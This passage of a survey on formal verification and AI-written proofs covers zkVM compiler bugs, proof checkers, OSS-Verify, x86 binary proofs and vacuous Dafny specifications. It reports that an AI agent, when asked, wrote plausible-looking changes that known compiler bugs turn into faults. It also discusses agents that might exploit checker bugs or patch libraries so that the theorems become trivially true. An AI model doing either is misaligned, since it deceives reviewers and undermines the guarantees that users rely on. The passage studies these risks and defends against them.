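Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026), in *Proving the Wrong Program*, studied how much this matters. They collected 88 known bugs in the Rust compiler and in LLVM, which the compiler uses to generate machine code, along with a small Rust program that triggers each one. On the zkVM SP1, 48 of the bugs led to a wrong output, and on another zkVM, Jolt, 46 did. Most of the others needed processor features that the zkVMs don't have.

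The researchers then looked for accidental damage in real projects. They compiled 13 programs from ten popular SP1 projects with and without the bugs, and 552 pairs built successfully. In 447 pairs, the two compiled files were identical, so the bug could have no effect. The other 105 pairs either contained the same code in a different arrangement or gave the same results on every input the researchers tried.

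Deliberate attacks were more successful. The researchers asked an AI agent to write changes that looked like ordinary improvements and were correct in the source code, but that a known compiler bug would turn into a fault. Each attempt paired one project with one bug. The agent succeeded in 12 of 366 attempts, and the successes covered 11 of 20 projects. The median cost was about $40 per project. In four of the successes, the program produced a wrong output. In the other eight, it failed on valid input, so the project could no longer produce a proof for that input.

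One change was to a program that edits signed photographs and proves that it made only the listed edits. The agent added a faster way to adjust brightness, with a check that sent the extreme setting of −128 to the old code. The check relied on the fact that the negative of −128 wraps round to −128 in 8-bit arithmetic. The buggy compiler treated the check as false because it compiled the code as if wrapping could not occur. At that setting, the program left the photograph unchanged, and the zkVM would have certified it as the darkened version.

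A reviewer would have been right to approve that change, and a formal proof about the source code would also have succeeded. The two experiments also support the earlier point about attackers and false assumptions, because the same compiler bugs were nearly harmless when they occurred by chance but not when someone was looking for a way to use them. The attacks relied on known bugs in the projects' compilers, so keeping those compilers up to date would have stopped them, though it wouldn't stop an attacker who had found a new bug and kept it secret.

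### Keel and the checker it replaced

Claude found over a hundred ways to get Linux's eBPF verifier to accept unsafe programs. The verifier also rejects many safe ones because its analysis is imprecise. A proposed extension called BCF lets a program outside the kernel supply a formal proof, or certificate, that a rejected operation is safe. A checker inside the kernel then determines whether the certificate is valid. The checker is about 5,000 lines of C, and a mistake in it could let an attacker load an unsafe program.

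Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (*Keel*, 2026) found 13 bugs in that checker while writing a formal description of it. Some of its mathematical rules were wrong. For some steps, the checker read the premises and then accepted whatever conclusion the certificate gave. Other bugs allowed access to memory outside the intended area. The researchers forged certificates that made the checker approve unsafe operations.

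Their replacement, Keel, has machine-checked proofs that it accepts a certificate only if the operation is safe according to the formula Keel receives, that it uses memory correctly, and that its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the input. The researchers compared the two checkers on 1,891 separate certificates and 64 million generated by fuzzing. Of the 1,891, Keel accepted every certificate that the old checker accepted, plus 16 valid ones it had rejected. Keel also rejected the forged certificates. Inside the kernel, it was 1.3 times as fast overall as the old checker.

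The comparison is useful because the two checkers do the same job and read the same files. It doesn't show how many bugs a second unverified version would have had if its developers had known about the first 13.

Keel also has a trusted base. Cai and colleagues list their descriptions of arithmetic, C and the kernel's functions, the tool that prints Keel as C code, the C compiler, and the part of the eBPF verifier that writes the formula to be proved. If that part writes the wrong formula, Keel will correctly check a proof of the wrong statement. The list omits Lean's kernel, which checked the proofs about Keel and had needed repairs that summer.

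### Whether a proof checker can replace human review

Formal proofs have taken too much work for most software. The first proof of seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to change this by writing the proofs. In his view, it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the proof checker will reject it and the model can try again. The checker is small and verified, which makes it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past it. People could then stop reading AI-written code, just as they no longer read the machine code that a compiler produces.

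The Lean flaws are direct evidence against the claim about checkers. Kleppmann might answer that Lean's official kernel, written in C++, isn't verified, so it lacks one of the properties he relies on. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes an attempt to build a checker that is written and verified in Lean. That would help, but users would run it as compiled code, so they would still need to trust the compiler and runtime.

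His argument works well for honest mistakes, because both of Lean's kernel flaws required a malicious program, which a model is very unlikely to write by accident. It works less well if the proof's author is trying to deceive the checker, or if an AI agent under pressure to get a proof accepted discovers that exploiting a bug is easier than finding a real proof. Monniaux and Boulmé could trust CompCert's developers not to deceive the checker, but people who accept proofs from unknown agents can't assume this.

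A perfect checker would not have prevented the lean-zip bugs either, because nobody had given it a theorem about the archive reader, and the runtime was outside Lean's logic. Kleppmann acknowledges part of this problem. He expects the main difficulty to become writing the right specification, which still takes expertise but much less work than writing a proof. Experts disagreed about whether IronFleet's specification was adequate, which shows how subtle this can be. But the runtime overflow was not a specification problem. His comparison with compilers also looks weaker after the study of zkVMs, because although people can usually do without reading machine code, an attacker may benefit from their not reading it.

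The best defence of Kleppmann's view is how well the verified parts performed. Yang and colleagues couldn't find a mistranslation in CompCert's optimiser, and Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in eight months. Apart from the Verdi function that ran out of memory, the failures in these studies were in code without proofs, in specifications, or in the tools and software underneath. Few human reviewers could make such complex code that reliable.

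Independent checkers can also reduce the risk from a faulty kernel. According to Lean, disagreements between them expose bugs that neither would catch alone. The forged Collatz proof needed one bug in each of two checkers, and the current version of Nanoda would have rejected it. But the benefit depends on the checkers being independent. Lean4Lean had the same flaw as the official kernel because the relevant part of its design was copied from the kernel's.

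A second independent checker helps most with accidental errors, which are unlikely to get past both. It helps less against an attacker who can search both checkers for bugs. The attacker needs to find one bug in each and combine them, as Kumar did, so the second checker may only double the work of searching.

Proofs can therefore greatly reduce how much code people need to review, but some code still needs review. For lean-zip, someone would still have had to read the theorems, notice that none covered the archive reader, and review that file as carefully as any unverified program. That could have caught the missing size check, but probably not the overflow in the runtime, since few people reviewing a Lean program would think to read the C++ code it runs on. The fuzzers found the overflow in less than a day.

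## AI-written proofs about compiled programs

A proof about lean-zip's compiled executable would have had to account for the runtime, where the fuzzers found the overflow. When a build links the runtime and the C library into the executable, the proof has to cover their machine code and any mistakes the compiler made.

Proofs of this kind are long because machine code breaks a program into many small steps, and few projects other than the seL4 kernel had the resources to produce one. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described joint work with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

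### From fuzzing harness to theorem

A proof needs a specification, and few open-source libraries have one. Many do have a fuzzing harness, because Google's OSS-Fuzz service continually tests open-source projects that supply one. The harness receives bytes and passes them to the library. A harness for a compression library might compress the bytes, decompress the result, and abort if the output differs from the original bytes.

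A fuzzer runs the harness on as many inputs as time allows. Anthropic and Theorem used the same harnesses to state theorems about every input up to a size limit. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, set out the steps of the system, which they call OSS-Verify:

1. A compiler turns the library, its harness and the C library into a single program for RISC-V, a processor design with a simple instruction set. The build also adds run-time checks called sanitizers, which stop the program if it touches memory it shouldn't or does something that the C standard leaves undefined. Errors that might have passed silently become crashes.
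2. A tool combines the program with Theorem's mathematical models of a RISC-V processor and a Linux process, and generates a theorem stating that the program never crashes. Nobody writes any of the theorem by hand.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq.
4. Rocq's checker accepts or rejects the proof.
5. If Claude finds a real bug on the way, it patches the library. The tool then generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proves that one instead.

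Roughly, the theorem for a program B is:

For every input x smaller than 64 MB, and every environment e in E, B exits normally when it runs on x in e.

E, the environment model, contains all the memory layouts and system call results that the model allows. The 64 MB limit is a setting, and raising it requires regenerating the theorem and repeating the proof.

If a harness checks something besides crashes, the theorem covers that too. For the compression harness, "never aborts" means that decompressing always restores the original data. No fuzzer could establish this by trying every input, because there are about 4.3 billion four-byte inputs alone, some forty times the number of runs in the lean-zip test.

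The system covered 239 entry points, the harness functions where a test begins. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof. A program of 18,000 instructions needed around 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction.

Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers seldom try because large inputs take longer to run.

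A prover that can patch the program could make the theorem easy to prove by making the library quit before doing anything, because a library that quits immediately never crashes. To guard against this, the developers penalised patches, gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged and audited every patch. Where a library needed a patch, the theorem covers only the patched version. It gives no guarantee about the old version, which still has the bug.

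### What left the trusted computing base

Claude was not in the TCB for these theorems, because the checker would reject a bad proof no matter who wrote it. The table compares their TCB with that of a proof about a library's source code.

| Component | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler, assembler and linker | Left | The proof is about the file they produced |
| C library and other linked libraries | Left | Their machine code is in that file |
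| Formal description of the C language | Left | The proof works with instructions, not C |
| Model of the RISC-V processor | Joined | It has to match real processors |
| Harness and exact wording of the theorem | Joined, in place of a hand-written specification | They define what counts as correct |
| Model of a Linux process | Stayed | It has to match what the real kernel does |
| Rocq's checker, with the OCaml compiler, operating system and hardware it runs on | Stayed | A flaw there could let a false proof through |

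The removals are valuable. If the compiled program contained the faulty `normpath` that most of the benchmark methods missed, a proof would have to cover that function's actual instructions and would fail.

Concluding that the program is memory-safe still requires some trust in the compiler, though. "Never crashes" implies "never touches the wrong memory" only if the compiler put the sanitizers' checks in the right places. If it left one out, the program could read past the end of a buffer and still exit normally, and the theorem would still be true.

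Few people will run the file that Claude proved correct. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most users run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically to glibc, the usual C library on Linux. A dynamically linked program loads its libraries when it starts, so an administrator can replace a library without changing the program. The proofs cover RISC-V programs with musl, a simpler C library, built in. Someone who compiles the same source for an x86 server again has to assume that the compiler and the C library are correct.

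The harness also deserves more suspicion than it used to get. A project's maintainers write it, and anyone who can change it can weaken the theorem. In the xz attack, Jia Tan used a maintainer's access to weaken the project's fuzzing.

Coq's record of about one critical bug a year and the flaws found in Lean's kernel during the summer suggest that including the checker in the last row of the table is more than a formality.

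### How well the model fits a real machine

The theorem applies to a real computer only if that computer behaves like one of the environments in E. But the model has to rule out some misbehaviour, and someone has to decide which. Almost no program could survive the hostile kernels that Checkoway and Shacham built, which returned false information about memory, so a model that included such kernels would make most of the theorems false.

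The models in this project describe a program with a single thread, meaning one sequence of instructions at a time. A program with several threads can fail when two threads change the same data at once. OpenNET lists threads, dynamic linking and misbehaving hardware among the risks that the proofs don't cover.

A second group worked on a more common kind of machine. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a machine-checked proof in Lean about an ordinary 64-bit x86 program with glibc built in. The proof covers the program from the moment Linux starts it until it exits, including glibc's own setup, memory allocation, and input and output. Leip believes it is the first published proof of this kind.

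The x86 instruction set is much harder to describe than RISC-V, and glibc adds to the difficulty. Before a C program on x86 reaches `main`, where the programmer's own code begins, glibc tends to execute about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl does on RISC-V. These include a call to `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text. That function has 14 instructions and four jumps in musl compiled for RISC-V, compared with 316 instructions and 45 jumps in the version glibc selected on the researchers' machine.

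The proved statement is that every run which reaches `main` ends in a specified way. A run may also crash or get stuck during glibc's preparations, though the theorem limits what the program can do before that, such as what it can print. It also depends on several assumptions, including these:

- The processor matches the one in the developers' test machine.
- The kernel never refuses `brk` or `mmap`, the calls through which a program obtains memory.
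- Nothing outside the process interferes with it.
- Nobody has changed glibc's tuning settings.

The first assumption is narrow because glibc picks its version of `strcmp` to suit the processor. On a server with a different processor, the same file may run instructions that the proof doesn't cover. The second assumption leaves out refused memory requests, which programmers often handle badly. Real kernels do refuse them, and the code for that case runs so rarely that mistakes in it can last for years.

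Leip states these limits and calls the release a research preview. The release is much closer to what people run than the RISC-V proofs are, but it covers only a few statements about particular programs, while Anthropic and Theorem covered 123 libraries. Zellic and V12 had started only in mid-September.

A formal description of existing software can be tested against that software. In another part of the Anthropic project, which OpenNET describes, an AI model wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. The interpreter gave the same result as CPython on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs, and the roughly 850 differences were all known edge cases. If the proof is sound, any such difference must come from the description or from the tools underneath,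 so this kind of test checks the assumptions behind the proof.

### A library with a proof and a bug

Even with a perfect model of the machine, the theorem only covers what the harness does. Lim and colleagues show the consequence with an invented library that reads data from a stream in pieces. The function with the bug looks roughly like this:

```c
size_t read_chunk(stream *s, char *out, size_t len) {
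    if (s->pos >= s->size) return 0;
    if (len > s->size) len = s->size;      /* the bug */
    memcpy(out, s->data + s->pos, len);
    s->pos += len;
    return len;
}
```

Here `size` is the length of the whole stream and `pos` is how much of it the caller has already read. The function should copy at most what remains, `size - pos`, but the marked line limits the request to `size`.

The fuzzing harness opens a stream, reads once into a 64-byte buffer, and closes it. On the first read, `pos` is 0, so the whole stream remains and the wrong limit happens to equal the right one. The harness therefore never crashes, whatever the stream contains, and a prover can establish this for all inputs up to 64 MB.

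Suppose a program opens a stream of 64 bytes and reads 40 bytes at a time, which the library is meant to allow. The first call copies bytes 0 to 39 and sets `pos` to 40. On the second call, `pos` is less than 64 and the request for 40 bytes is within the limit of 64, so both checks pass and the function copies bytes 40 to 79. The stream ends at byte 63, so the last 16 bytes come from whatever lies next to it in memory, which might be another user's data.

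The proof is correct, but a user who sees "verified" beside the library's name will probably assume the proof covers a second read.

Having the harness call the functions in random order would not fix this, because it would soon try to read from a stream it had never opened, and crash. The theorem would then be false because of a mistake in the harness, even if the library had no bugs. The harness has to allow exactly what the library's contract permits.

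### Covering every legal sequence of calls

Lim and colleagues propose a "verification harness" that treats its input as a list of instructions. In their example, one byte selects whether to open, read or close, and the next byte supplies a length. The harness skips any instruction that would break the contract, such as a read when no stream is open. Different inputs produce different sequences of calls, so a theorem about all inputs covers all the sequences the harness can produce. An input that decodes to "open 64 bytes, read 40, read 40" exposes the bug above, so no prover could establish the theorem for the faulty library.

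In their workflow, one AI agent studies the library's code and documentation to work out the contract. A second writes the harness and improves it until the library's functions all get called, as far as possible. A third writes the ordering rules as formulas in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The rule that a program may read only from an open stream is

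(¬read W open) ∧ G(close → X(¬read W open)).

¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", G means "at every point" and X means "from the next step". "¬read W open" means that no read happens until an open does. The whole formula forbids reads before the first open, and after each close until the next open. A language model and some spot checks test the formulas, and a last stage reconciles them with the harness. People then inspect the result, and the researchers say this inspection took only light effort.

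The aim is a theorem about every well-behaved program that uses the library, but the example harness does not quite cover them all. It reduces the length of each read to a number from 0 to 63, so it never tries 64, the length that the original fuzzing harness used. It also keeps only one stream open at a time, so it would miss a bug that needs two, although Lim and colleagues count several open streams as legitimate use. These gaps are small and the harness is only an illustration, but they occur in about fifty lines of code in a paper by fuzzing experts.

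Lim and colleagues built verification harnesses for 29 of the 32 libraries in the Anthropic project that have published proofs. They left out one that was really an application and two cryptographic libraries, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, which have more than 2,000 functions each. A harness for either would have been too large for people to review properly.

On average, the original fuzzing harnesses used 22.1% of a library's functions, and the new ones use 89.3%. The share rose from 6.5% to 100% for cJSON, a library that reads a common data format, and from 58.0% to 93.2% for zlib. The agents also extracted 234 ordering rules. The percentages count which functions appear in a harness, not how many call sequences or arguments it covers, so a library at 100% may still have untested uses. The low starting figure is more telling because it means the theorem left out most of the functions in these "verified"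 libraries.

Lim and colleagues have not proved the new theorems. They published the harnesses as challenges, because the proofs will be harder. With one fixed sequence of calls, a prover can follow the program from start to finish. With sequences of any length, it needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every legal call keeps true. For the stream library, the invariant is

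0 ≤ `pos` ≤ `size`.

A correct `read_chunk` would preserve this invariant, since it would add at most `size - pos` to `pos`. The faulty version breaks it on the second read, when `pos` becomes 80. Invariants for real libraries have to describe complicated structures in memory, and the prover has to work with them at the level of machine instructions.

The harnesses are already useful without proofs. The researchers found new bugs by using them for ordinary fuzzing. If the proofs are completed, they will supply the library's half of an assume-guarantee argument, and each program's developers will still have to show that their code calls the library correctly.

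### Proving that messages stay secret

A theorem can also establish more than the absence of crashes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the compiled ARM version of libsignal, the reference code for the Signal messaging protocol. One of these properties is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a phone's current keys can't use them to decrypt earlier messages.

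Here a person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and a separate team of agents wrote the proofs without supervision. The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long and depend on about 26,000 lines of specification and processor description that people have to trust. Those 26,000 lines are 0.4% of the total, but three times the length of the seL4 kernel.

The researchers also tried older versions of Signal with known flaws. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes a Wired report that the system identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not be verified. This is a good test of a specification, because one that was too weak might have let the flawed versions pass. The system found no new flaws in the current code it examined, which was again a harness for sessions and messages between two people. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses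 AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the harness did not include all of libsignal.

### Accepted proofs that establish little

Both projects started from existing software. When an AI system writes a new program, it may also write the specification, and then nobody else has said what the program should do. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, studied programs of this kind in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. In Dafny, an `ensures` clause states what must be true of a function's result. The researchers distinguish three points of failure:

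- The verifier rejects the program.
- The verifier accepts it, but no `ensures` clause refers to a specification of the task.
- A clause does refer to a specification, but the specification doesn't capture what the user wanted.

Suppose a program must return the largest number in a list. Without an `ensures` clause, Dafny still checks things such as whether the program finishes, but it proves nothing about the answer. If the specification requires only that the result be at least 0, a program that always returns 0 passes, even though the correct answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

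Vempaty and colleagues measured the second kind of failure by reproducing another team's method with Claude Opus 4.7. On HumanEval, a set of simple Python tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 programs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no `ensures` clause, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined specification. That share was 2.7% and 2.3% on two other sets of tasks.

The problem is less serious than those numbers suggest. The method's prompt included an example with no `ensures` clause, and Claude may have followed it. The researchers also admit that a clause can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification. The result shows that an acceptance rate is a poor summary of what a system has proved, but it is much weaker evidence of how often a model would write an empty specification when asked for a complete one.

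For the third kind, Vempaty and colleagues used their own system, which rejects any program without such a reference. They tested it on two sets of Rust tasks. In the first set, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) failed tests withheld from the system, and in the second, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) did. Possible causes include weak specifications, errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, and errors in the tests, but the researchers didn't separate them.

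A further check turned each specification into a small program and tried it on right and wrong answers. Of the 1,316 programs in the second set that were verified and had also passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) passed this and the related checks. So a correct program often came with a doubtful specification. That does no harm at first, but a later edit could break the program and verification would still pass, much as IronFleet passed verification after Fonseca's team disabled one of its safeguards.

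### Writing the specification

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would make proofs cheap and wrote that he would then prefer AI-written code to handwritten code. Proofs have largely become cheap, and the argument since then has been over what they guarantee.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a post by Boris Cherny, who leads development of Claude Code. Cherny had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise one of Anthropic's software kits, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company Runtime Verification sells this kind of work, accept that the bugs were real and call the result good news, but they object that a run like this doesn't establish that the code is correct. They think the difficulty now lies in choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

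In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but complains that people mean many different things by "formally verified". The proofs from that autumn support his complaint, since the same label could describe a library that doesn't crash when a harness calls it once, an x86 program that ends properly if it reaches `main`, and a messaging program that keeps old messages secret from a thief.

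The developers reply that these are limits of a first version, which further work can remove one at a time. The size limit is adjustable. The next steps include reducing the resources each proof needs, reusing the proof of a shared library for every program that contains it, and extending the models to more processors and to programs with several threads. Zellic's proof for x86 appeared eight days after Anthropic's announcement, and DeepMind's for ARM eleven days after that, so the reply looks right, at least for processors.

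Theorem also thinks that software can generate many of the specifications. Its *lf-lean* describes rocq-dove, a tool for translating programs from Rocq to Lean. For any Rocq program, the tool produces the theorem that a correct translation must satisfy and grades an AI model's translation and proof against that theorem. Theorem argues that much ordinary programming resembles translation, because a new feature often rearranges existing ones without changing what they do, so the specification for the new code follows from the old.

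This works when an older program already behaves correctly. If the old program has a security flaw, a faithful translation will have it too. It also doesn't help with a rule that nobody has written down. "Never crashes" can be the same rule for every library, which is why Anthropic and Theorem could generate it 239 times. The upload function's policy is specific to one server, and the function could break it without crashing, since a program that overwrites `/etc/passwd` exits normally.

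To prove that a compiled version of the function follows that policy, a developer would have to make the harness check that every file the program writes is under `/srv/uploads`. The model of Linux would have to include folders, permissions and symbolic links, and allow for the race between the check and the write. Claude could probably draft all of this, but someone who knows how the server is set up would still have to notice if the model left out symbolic links.
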